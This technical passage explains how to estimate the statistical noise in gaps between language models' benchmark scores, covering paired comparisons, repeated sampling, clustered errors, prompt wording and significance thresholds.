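How hard a question is for models correlates only weakly to moderately with how hard it is for people. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked exam questions by how well 21 models answered them and compared the ranking with results from human test takers. The correlation ranged from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. *RIDE* (2025) reports a closer match for 35 models on 2,000 mathematics problems, with a correlation of −0.52 between human-rated difficulty and the models' average accuracy. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically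 Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), the correlation between the probability a model gave to the correct answer and human success was between 0.32 and 0.56 on the best-matching set of reading questions.

Part of the mismatch comes from questions that are too easy for models. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, more than 90% of the models solved 70%, which leaves little variation among models to compare with human results. People and models also have different strengths. A question that requires recalling an obscure fact may be hard for students but easy for any system trained on a large amount of text, regardless of which text.

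Questions that are hard for some models tend to be hard for new models too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 models per dataset. The estimates had little relation to most human-based measures, such as school grade. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models, which had not contributed to the estimates, fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. These results are consistent with models sharing a difficulty ranking that differs from the human one. They don't show where that ranking comes from, because the Qwen3 models may have had much the same training as the others.

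The leaderboard regressions provide some evidence that shared development makes models' errors more alike. Models with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers 7.6 points more often than other pairs, and question difficulty can't explain this difference because all pairs answered the same questions. But agreement on the Hugging Face leaderboard was about 30 points above chance on average, so most of the excess must have another source. That source could be web text that all developers use, or the questions themselves. Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, and a mistake in the answer key can make two good models appear to share an error.

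In the estimation study, mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the error that models shared. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing them changed the average shared error per question by only about 5%.

Distillation can make even models from different companies alike. Tieman and Markou suspect that distillation, shared data and shared architectures all contribute to the similarity they observed, but they didn't test these causes separately. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to avoid similarity caused by distillation, though that doesn't rule out distillation between companies. Their preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. The trend toward similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions,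 so later training may matter too.

Contamination could have a similar effect if several models had seen the answers to the same questions during training. Spiro tested for this by removing the 27% of forecasting questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. The average error correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. The shared outcomes inflate both figures, so this is only weak evidence against contamination as a cause.

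Separating intrinsic difficulty from shared training would take a controlled experiment, which none of the studies discussed here ran. Researchers could train several models by the same method on collections of text that don't overlap, draw many answers to newly written questions, and estimate r. They could then repeat this with models trained on the same text by different methods. If r stayed about as high when the text differed, overlapping data could not be the main cause. If it also stayed high when the methods differed, intrinsic difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

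The cause of the similarity doesn't affect the standard error of a gap already measured, but it affects how far the present figures apply to future models. If most of the similarity comes from the questions, a new developer's model should tend to miss much the same questions as existing models. If it comes from shared data or distillation, a model with unusual training could have a much lower r, and comparisons with it would contain more data noise.

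## Settings in which the question set matters more

The question set can account for a much larger share of the noise in one model's average score than in the gap between two models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, split the variance of an average MMLU score among several causes. Differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and differences between categories for another 7.7%. This seems to contradict the finding that randomness in the answers is often the larger source of noise, but Wang analyzed the gap between two models rather than an average score.

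### What the MMLU breakdown describes

Messing gave 200 MMLU questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 and GPT-4o. Each model answered every question eight times for each combination of four prompt wordings and three temperatures. This produced 288 answers per question, or 57,600 in total.

The percentages are shares of the variance of the mean of all these answers. Besides the 79.9% from the questions, 10.5% came from questions that suited some models better than others, and 2.7% from the prompt wording. Randomness in the answers hardly affects this mean, because averaging 288 answers per question divides the variance it causes by 288 but leaves the differences between questions unchanged. Randomness would therefore have a small share even if individual answers varied a great deal.

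An April 2026 version of the paper gives the variance of individual answers before averaging, which can be used to calculate what such data imply for a gap between two models. The figures in the table apply when each model answers each question once and both models receive the same wording. For a benchmark of N questions, each figure is divided by N.

| Source of variance | In one model's score | In the gap between two models |
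|---|---|---|
| Questions that are harder for every model | 0.071 | 0 |
| Questions that are harder in this wording | 0.011 | 0 |
| Questions that suit one model better than another | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Randomness in the answers | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| Total | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Share due to randomness | 20% | 48% |

Data noise has four times the variance of prediction noise in one model's score, but the two are about equal in the gap between two models' scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, likewise excludes the questions' overall difficulty from the error variance when comparing models.

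These figures also imply a correlation r of about 0.73 between two models' success chances, close to the 0.69 calculated earlier for models from different developers. P/D is 0.25, just below the 1 − r of 0.27, so prediction noise does not quite dominate the gap.

The 48% is a rough estimate. The April version used five wordings, apparently including one that Messing later dropped because many answers were cut off. The figure for randomness also includes effects the analysis didn't model, such as a wording that makes a question harder for only one model. The true share of prediction noise could therefore be lower.

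The scoring method can change the breakdown too. In another of Messing's experiments, three models judged how conservative 150 texts were. When the models rated each text from 1 to 5, differences between texts in the same category made up 72.4% of the variance. When they chose the more conservative of two texts, that share was 13.1%, and disagreements between models and variation between repetitions made up most of the rest. Messing warns that the two versions of the experiment also presented the texts differently, so the scoring method may not explain the whole change.

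### Why the studies reach different results

Four features of a study largely determine which source of noise comes out larger.

| Study | Quantity | Same-question pairing | Answers | Models | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, MMLU | Mean score | No | Multiple choice, 288 per question averaged | Three developers | Questions |
| Wang, MATH 500 | Gap | Yes | Sampled solutions to mathematics problems | Different open models | Answers |
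| Wang, SWE-bench checkpoints | Gap | Yes | Attempts at fixing software | Nearly identical | Answers |
| Wang, CRUXEval at temperature 0.2, no written reasoning | Gap | Yes | Short and nearly deterministic | GPT and open models | Questions |

The first row doesn't contradict the second and third, because it differs from them in every column. The last row is an exception to the general pattern, because data noise is larger even though the gap is paired. Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that the two models share, but it can't make prediction noise larger than data noise if the answers hardly vary.

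A study that reports only the share of variance that comes from questions doesn't give readers enough to judge a gap between models. They also need to know how much of that share is difficulty common to all models, which cancels when the models are compared, and how much is specific to one model. Separating the two requires repeated answers to the same questions, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains.

### When data noise dominates a gap

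The clearest case is a benchmark that doesn't sample answers. On a multiple-choice test, the software can take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* contains such results for 150 models, from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Apart from rounding effects, a model scored this way gets the same result every time, so all the noise in a gap comes from the choice of questions.

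Miller recommends a different use of the probabilities for tests where the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. The model's score on each question is the probability it gives to the correct option, so a probability of 0.7 earns a score of 0.7. This score has the same expected value as the grade of a sampled answer, but no prediction noise.

In one of Miller's examples, two models' scores of this kind are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model has a data variance of 1/12. Without pairing, the gap has a variance of 1/6. Pairing reduces this to 1/12, all of which is data variance. (The paper gives 1/9, but its own formula yields 1/12.) If the same models were instead scored on one sampled answer to each of the same questions, the gap would have another 1/3 of prediction variance, which would make up 80% of the new total.

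Sampled answers can also be nearly deterministic. Stanford AIMS Lab says randomness is usually minimal on right-or-wrong questions because most models answer them deterministically. Experiments with repeated runs show that this doesn't generally hold for long mathematical solutions or agent tasks, but it's more plausible for short factual questions. On MMLU, Messing found that answers to identical requests varied most on science and mathematics questions, and suggests that small differences early in a chain of reasoning lead to different final answers. A leading model can also be consistent on long tasks if most of them are well within its abilities, as GPT-6 Astra was on desktop tasks.

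The question set also matters more when the models have different strengths. Suppose a benchmark draws 100 questions at random from a pool that is half algebra and half geometry. Model A has a 0.9 chance of solving each algebra question and a 0.3 chance of solving each geometry question, and model B has the opposite chances. Both average 60%. Their chances differ by 0.6 on every question, with A ahead on algebra and B ahead on geometry, so the data variance of the gap is 0.6², or 0.36. The prediction variance is 0.30. With 100 questions, the data standard error is 6.0 points and the prediction standard error is 5.5.

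In that example, the data noise comes entirely from the mix of topics. If the benchmark's makers always include 50 questions of each kind, the mix stays the same and the data noise disappears. Real models differ less sharply, since their chances of success are usually positively correlated across questions. Data noise is the larger part of the total noise only when the models' strengths differ greatly or their answers are fairly consistent.

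Finally, data noise can dominate when an evaluator averages many answers per question, because averaging reduces only the prediction noise. Wang's measured ratios imply that this typically takes at least five answers on MATH 500 and more than 70 for the SWE-bench Verified checkpoints.

### Questions that come in groups

All these calculations treat the questions as independent, so they can understate the standard error when several questions share a passage, as on the reading test DROP.

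Miller corrects for this with *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the overall score and adds a term for questions in the same group. This term is found by multiplying the two scores' distances from the average score for every pair of questions in the same group, summing the products, and dividing by the square of the number of questions. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products cancel and the standard error stays about the same.

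Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The table's last two columns are calculated from Miller's figures, assuming groups of equal size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions | Correlation within a group |
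|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | About 1,000 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | About 700 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | About 2,900 | 0.09 |

The effect depends on the size of the groups and how similar the scores within them are. If each group has m questions whose scores have a correlation of c, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c, so even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large.

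These increases are for single scores and don't carry over directly to gaps between models. For a gap, the correction widens the error bar only if one model tends to do better than the other on whole groups of questions.

SWE-bench raises the same concern because many of its tasks come from the same software repository and so share a codebase, a testing system and conventions. A model that knows one project well, perhaps from its training data, could have an advantage on dozens of tasks. Wang's paired results don't include a correction for this.

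Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 50 from each of ten repositories, and the differences between two models' success chances have a correlation of 0.1 within a repository. The data variance of the gap is then 5.9 times as large as the figure calculated by treating the tasks as independent.

For checkpoints like those in Wang's SWE-bench Verified results, this correction would raise the data standard error from 0.22 to about 0.53 points and the total standard error from 1.9 to about 2.0. Prediction noise would still be much larger than the data standard error. For the models from different developers in the earlier 500-question example, the data standard error would rise from 1.4 to about 3.5 points, going from smaller to larger than the prediction noise of 1.8 points.

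The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Measuring it would require a clustered analysis of gaps between separately developed models, and even that estimate would be uncertain with only ten groups. The correction is needed for a claim about fixing bugs in software projects generally, but someone who cares only about these ten projects can treat them as fixed and count only the choice of tasks within each project as data noise.

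### The wording of the prompt

A score can also change when the evaluator words the same question differently. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brittlebench* by altering the prompts of established benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos and extra spaces, surrounded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrased questions. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the altered prompt kept all the information needed to answer.

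The researchers compared six open models from the Llama and Qwen families before and after each alteration. A single alteration changed the order of the six models in 63% of cases. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the rankings most, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation had much less effect.

The 63% counts any change in the order, including two closely matched models trading places. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so randomness in the answers could also account for some of the changes. But some of the effects were too large for randomness to explain. The most harmful padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks by 21.6 points, compared with 5.4 for Qwen3-32B and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

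Brittlebench also splits the variance of each model's results into the variation between questions and how often the model switches between right and wrong on different versions of the same question. The second part made up roughly half the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Because there was only one run, the second part also includes randomness in the answers, so the researchers treat it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

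On MMLU, Brittlebench attributed more than half of the variance to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributed only 2.7% to wording. One reason for the difference is that Brittlebench includes deliberately damaged prompts, while Messing's main analysis used four intact ones. Messing also tried a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Some answers to that prompt were cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share related to wording to 70%.

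The two percentages also measure different things. If a new wording makes a model miss one question and get another right, Romanou and colleagues count both changes, even though the model's total score stays the same. Messing's percentage describes the average score, where such changes largely cancel out.

For a gap between two models, the important distinction is between effects on particular questions and effects on a model's whole score. Effects on particular questions tend to average out as the benchmark grows. A wording that lowers one model's score by four points across the board and leaves the other's unchanged shifts the gap by four points, however many questions there are:

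variance of the gap = (variance from individual questions and answers)/N + variance from the wording's effect on the whole gap

Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the effect of its wording. Every run contains the same four-point shift from the wording, so the runs can agree closely and still give a gap that would be different with another wording. To measure this effect, an evaluator has to test both models with several wordings and compare the gaps.

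An evaluator can also draw a separate wording for each question. Wang counts the resulting variation from prompt formatting as prediction noise. Because the effects of the wordings are independent across questions, their effect on the average score shrinks as the number of questions grows, which doesn't happen when the whole benchmark uses one wording.

More questions can even make an error bar more misleading when it ignores the effect of wording. Messing used language models to judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In a simulation based on these results, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and a single prompt. The intervals contained the average result across all judges and prompts reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The larger sample narrowed each interval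 around the result for its particular judge and prompt.

For agents, the scaffold can have a similar effect, because it determines the instructions and tools a model receives. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts at the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. The published error bars, which reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once Messing allowed for some models doing better in particular scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

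Two models' intervals can overlap even when the gap between them is significant, so it is more direct to compare the gap with the size of the scaffold effect. Messing estimated that this effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points for each model. If the effects on two models are independent, they alone give the gap in one scaffold a standard error of about 4.9 points. A lead of less than about 9.7 points in that scaffold would then be too small to show that one model is better across scaffolds of this kind, even with unlimited tasks and repetitions.

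## What averaging repeated answers achieves

An evaluator can reduce prediction noise without writing new questions by drawing several answers per question from each model and comparing the averages. Averaging usually helps more with a gap between two models than with one model's score, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise from the gap.

### The standard error with K answers per question

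Averaging K independent answers to each question divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged. For a benchmark of N questions,

standard error of the gap = √[(data variance of the gap + prediction variance of the gap / K) / N]

Suppose models A and B both have the spread of success chances from the earlier 100-question example, and their chances correlate at 0.9 across questions. The table gives standard errors in percentage points.

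| Answers per question (K) | One model's score | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Averaging an unlimited number of answers to each question would reduce the standard error of one model's score by a third and that of the gap between two models by almost three-quarters. Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. Going from one answer to four lowers the standard error of the gap by 2.4 points, while going from 10 to 25 lowers it by only 0.4.

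Additional answers help less once the prediction variance divided by K, the number of answers averaged per question, is small compared with the data variance. The two are equal when K is the ratio of the gap's prediction variance to its data variance, which is 12.5 in this example. The standard error is then 1.41 times its lower limit, so more answers can reduce it by at most 29%.

The two models can use different values of K, because each model's prediction variance shrinks as its own number of answers grows. A developer who tests many new versions against one baseline can store a thousand baseline answers per question and reuse them. The baseline then adds almost no prediction noise, which roughly halves the prediction variance of each comparison.

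Repeated answers do not count as extra questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* tested 16 models on 99 coding problems, with each model answering every problem five times. Treating each model's 495 answers as independent gave confidence intervals for single scores that were typically about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as they should be for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

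### Pairing and averaging on HumanEval

Wang estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for two typical models that each solve about half of them. The figures are in percentage points.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
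| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Used alone, pairing and averaging each remove half of the gap's variance, as the Beta model predicts. Pairing removes the data half, and averaging removes the prediction half. Using both would remove all of it if the models had identical success chances. For real models, 1 to 2 points remain, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.74 to 0.93 between their success chances if the Beta model describes each model's spread correctly.

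The choice of analysis affects which published differences count as significant. Wang notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired 95% intervals of about 7 points either side of each HumanEval score. By that method, two scores would have to differ by about 10 points to be significant, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

Averaging can help more when the models are nearly identical. In the two training runs that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified, the data standard error of the gap was about a sixth of the prediction standard error, so the prediction variance was about 36 times the data variance. Averaging 36 answers per question makes the two variances about equal. The total standard error is then about √2/6, or 0.24, of the original prediction standard error, so the comparison can detect effects about a quarter as large as with one answer per question.

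This is expensive, since 36 answers to each of 500 tasks means 18,000 attempts per model. Nine answers per task would take a quarter as many attempts and reduce the standard error to 0.37 of its original value. Unlimited answers would reduce it to 0.17 of that value.

### The smallest gap a comparison can reliably detect

If the true gap between two models is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured gap will pass the significance threshold only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower it as to raise it. *Power* is the probability that a comparison finds a significant result when there is a real gap of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires a true gap of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Miller uses this to calculate the smallest detectable gap:

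smallest detectable gap = 2.80 × √[(data variance of the gap + prediction variance of A / K + prediction variance of B / K) / N]

Miller applies the formula to 198 questions and the earlier pair of models, whose chances of success are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The data variance of their gap is 1/12, and each model's prediction variance is 1/6.

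| Answers per question | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 10.0 points |
| 4 | 8.1 points |
| 10 | 6.8 points |
| Unlimited | 5.7 points |

In Miller's paper, the smallest detectable gap falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points as the number of answers per question, K, rises from 1 to 10. These figures use a data variance of 1/9 instead of 1/12. Correcting the variance makes averaging slightly more effective, but no number of answers per question is enough to detect a five-point gap on 198 questions.

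The same formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a chosen gap. Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation for detecting a three-point gap with no prediction noise. With the corrected variance, that calculation gives about 730 questions. If the models give one sampled answer per question, the number rises to about 3,630.

### How many runs to compare two agents

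Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and calculated how many runs per agent would be needed to detect improvements of various sizes. The table gives their results for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The columns are for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations between runs that they observed.

| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
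|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs. The 36 runs for a one-point improvement match Wang's 36 answers only by coincidence.

The calculation assumes that both agents have the same standard deviation between runs, that the evaluator knows it, and that scores follow a normal distribution. Normality seems a reasonable approximation, because 11 of the 12 sets of ten runs passed a standard test for it, though a test on ten runs can miss moderate departures. The standard deviation is harder to know, because an estimate from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. The required number of runs depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it could easily be 50% higher than calculated.

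The calculation also treats the 500 tasks as fixed, because it uses Miller's formula with the data variance set to zero. Supporting a claim about software bugs in general takes more runs. If two agents were as alike as Wang's SWE-bench Verified checkpoints, whose gaps had 0.22 points of data noise, detecting a two-point improvement would take 10 runs instead of 9, and detecting a one-point improvement would take 57 instead of 36. For the models from different developers in the earlier 500-question example, data noise alone was 1.4 points, so a true gap of less than about 3.9 points could not be detected reliably with any number of runs.

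### More questions or more answers

An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of answers from each model can spread them over many questions or repeat fewer questions. If B is that number, then N = B/K, and the variance of the gap is

(K × data variance of the gap + prediction variance of the gap) / B

The total number of answers needed to detect a gap is smallest with one answer per question (K = 1), because repeating questions doesn't reduce data noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap with one answer per question takes about 3,630 questions, and therefore about 3,630 answers from each model. With ten answers per question, it takes about 1,020 questions but about 10,200 answers from each model.

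New questions are rarely free, however. Someone has to write and check them, and a widely used benchmark has a fixed set. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the best number of answers for a single score when questions have a cost. The same reasoning applies to a gap:

best K = √[(prediction variance / data variance) × (cost of a new question / cost of an answer)]

For a gap between two models, the variances are those of the difference in their scores, and an "answer" means one answer from each model. With Wang's ratio of 36, the best K is 6 if a new question costs as much as a pair of answers, and 60 if it costs 100 times as much.

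Repeated answers help much less with a single model's score. On the 99 coding problems, five answers per problem would be best only if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as an answer. Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by just 14%, and by 23% for the model that would benefit most. One reason is that the models ran at a temperature of 0.3 and, on average, either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For a gap between two models like the median one, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by about 31% if the models' chances of success on each problem had a correlation of 0.7, and by 52% if the correlation were 0.9.

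Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the trade-off in a paired comparison of two versions of a system that searches the web for documents and answers questions from them. One version planned all its search queries in advance, and the other adjusted later queries based on what it had already found. Both answered the same questions, and the score gave partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. The three designs in the table each used about 34 million tokens.

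| Questions | Searches per question | Final answers per search | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the one with five final answers per search. It also matters which part of an agent's work the evaluator repeats, because repeating only the last step does not average out the randomness in the steps before it. On the 174 questions, going from one final answer per search to five reduced the standard error only from 1.67 to 1.54. On a separate set of 48 questions, going from one complete search to five reduced it from 4.21 to 2.83.

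The result was less clear when efficiency was measured per dollar. Repeating final answers required fewer than half as many search requests as adding questions, and the model's provider discounted repeated text. The two approaches were about equally efficient, with a wide margin of error.

Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget to estimate one model's MMLU score from a pool of 200 questions. One plan, based on a small pilot study, asked new questions until the pool ran out and then asked the same questions in other wordings. Asking each question three times in the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as this plan. Asking each question once in a single wording brought no further improvement after the pool ran out, and at large budgets it had about twice the plan's error. These results are for a single score, which repeated answers improve least, but the advice to vary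 the wording also applies to gaps between models if a wording can favor one of them.

Repeats can also show how precise a score is. If a model always gives the same result on each task, one run gives its exact average on those tasks, but the evaluator has to repeat some tasks to check whether its results are consistent. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) use this idea to construct narrower confidence intervals in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They took five recorded answers to each of 880 tasks in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and tried to estimate the average of all 4,400 from only 1,100. They used one answer to every task and a second answer to 220 tasks chosen at random. From the number of disagreements within those 220 pairs, they calculated a bound on how far the unseen answers could move the average.

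The method gave narrower intervals than drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 answers at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals are for one model's average over a fixed set of tasks and planned runs, so they leave out data noise and don't directly measure the gap between two models. The advantage disappeared in other settings. When each run consisted of up to two attempts by an agent, the method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions.

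Choosing questions carefully can also save money. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, provides no evidence about which is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend removing questions on which the two models are unlikely to differ. They could drop almost half of MMLU-Pro while keeping most of the questions that distinguished a model from a compressed version of itself. The shortened benchmark is suitable only for that kind of comparison, because removing questions changes both the scores and the size of the gap.

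All these choices depend on the ratio of prediction variance to data variance, which an evaluator can estimate from a pilot study. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends two or three runs, but a pilot with so few runs needs many questions. On Ning and colleagues' 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to differences between searches was 16.5% with two searches per question and 55% with five.

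### Why a lower temperature or a fixed seed is no substitute

Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent and takes less computation than averaging, but it can turn prediction noise, which averaging could remove, into data noise that remains however many answers are averaged. In Miller's true-or-false example, setting the temperature to 0 triples the data variance of a score, from 1/12 to 1/4.

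Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would also raise the data variance of the gap between two such models from 1/12 to 1/4, if their results still had a correlation of 0.5. With 198 questions, the smallest detectable gap would then be 10.0 points, the same as with two answers per question at temperature 1. More answers per question would reduce that figure toward 5.7 at temperature 1, but would not change it at temperature 0, because every answer to a question would be the same.

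Ning and colleagues gave their system the same documents at temperatures of 0.7 and 0, and found that reducing randomness did not make their comparison more precise. Repeated answers disagreed 14.3% of the time at 0.7 and 3.4% at 0, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed, from 2.36 points to 2.38.

Fixing the random seed makes the software repeat the same random choices, so a second run should give the same score. That score is still one draw from the range of scores the model could have received. Its typical error is no smaller, but the evaluator can no longer see it by rerunning the test.

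The exception is a comparison of two similar models that use the same random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that sharing the numbers requires nothing extra, because the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is already suitable.

However, sharing random numbers between models can change a ranking based on head-to-head wins. When another model judged answers to 500 chat prompts, Llama-3.1-8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place if they generated their answers independently. When they shared random numbers, the original alone ranked first.

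### When an average is the wrong measure

Averaging repeated answers estimates how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. Many users can make several attempts and combine the answers, and Wang gives examples in which doing so changes how the models compare.

Suppose model A has a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 0.9 chance, so the average gap is 30 points. If each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both approach 100% accuracy and the gap disappears, because the correct answer is the most likely one on every question. Model A would still need more computation, with about 40 votes per question to match the accuracy of a single answer from model B.

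A reliable way to check answers can even reverse a gap. In another of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while model B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Model B's average score is 50%, compared with 10% for model A. But if a program can verify the answers, as with formal proofs, model A moves ahead at seven attempts per question and eventually solves everything, while model B stays at 50%. Wang warns that training after the initial stage can raise a model's average in this way while making its answers less diverse.

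In a milder case from Bjarnason and colleagues' results, DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature and Devstral-2 at temperature 0 had average scores one point apart in the R2E-Gym scaffold, 34.4% and 35.4%. Over five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and Devstral-2 solved 60.3%.

Averaging can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A always has a 0.60 chance of success and model B a 0.61 chance. With one answer per question, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, far too large to detect a one-point difference. About 375 answers per question would detect it with 80% power. With enough answers, any consistent difference would become detectable, however small. A detectable difference may still not matter in practice, and in this example majority voting would bring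 both models close to 100%.

Wang still recommends averages for most controlled experiments, such as tests of a new model architecture, training objective or optimization method. The expected effect is usually small, and the researcher wants to know whether the change helped at all. Such changes are not designed to raise the score on one benchmark, and they are unlikely to improve the average merely by making answers more uniform. If a change could do that, as with some forms of reinforcement learning, the researcher can also report results with majority voting or several verified attempts.

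Checking whether a faster version of a model has become worse is a similar task. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 8B with a version that stored some of its intermediate calculations less precisely. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. Comparing only the two versions' overall scores could not distinguish this drop from noise, but in a question-by-question comparison, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in 50,000 tests. They also found that drops as small as 0.3 points could be statistically significant. Detecting a drop that small takes about 30,000 questions with one answer each if the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, which the paper describes as typical.

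## How to read a small gap between two published scores

A developer who has every answer from two versions of a model can detect a drop of less than a percentage point, but a reader of a launch announcement usually has only two percentages, sometimes with the number of questions and runs. These figures are enough for a rough test, because under Wang's rule of thumb the standard error of a gap depends only on the models' accuracy and the number of questions.

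### The gap needed at the 5% level

Suppose two models each answered the same N questions once, and let p be the average of their two scores. By the rule, the gap is significant if it is larger than

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/N]

The table gives this threshold in percentage points.

| Questions | Example | Average score 50% | 60% or 40% | 75% or 25% | 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 10.7 |
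| 89 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 164 | HumanEval | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | DS-1000 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 14,042 | MMLU | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The comparisons in *Eval-Arena*, which used older models, provide a check.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap | Rule at 50% |
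|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| CRUXEval, finding an input | 800 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On HumanEval, gaps between 5 and 10 points were significant for some pairs of models but not others, and the rule's threshold is near the middle of that range. The rule is too strict on HellaSwag, where it would require a gap of 0.6 points even at 90% accuracy. This is probably because evaluators often score such tests without sampling answers, so the gap contains no prediction noise.

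The rule is too lenient when models are guessing at random or have very different strengths. If the models answered different questions, the threshold is 1.41 times as high. For example, laboratories used different tasks for the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). When a benchmark gives partial credit, the rule tends to overstate the noise, because scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average.

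### Three possible conclusions

A reader can draw one of three conclusions from a small gap: there is no detectable difference between the models, one model does better on these particular questions, or one model is better at questions of this kind. The third conclusion needs the most evidence because data noise, as well as prediction noise, could explain the gap.

The number of runs affects the last two conclusions differently. The next table shows what to multiply the rule's threshold by when each score averages several runs. It uses the earlier example of models from different developers, in which prediction noise makes up a third of each score's variance and the models' success chances have a correlation of 0.69.

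| Runs averaged per model | Better on these questions | Better at questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
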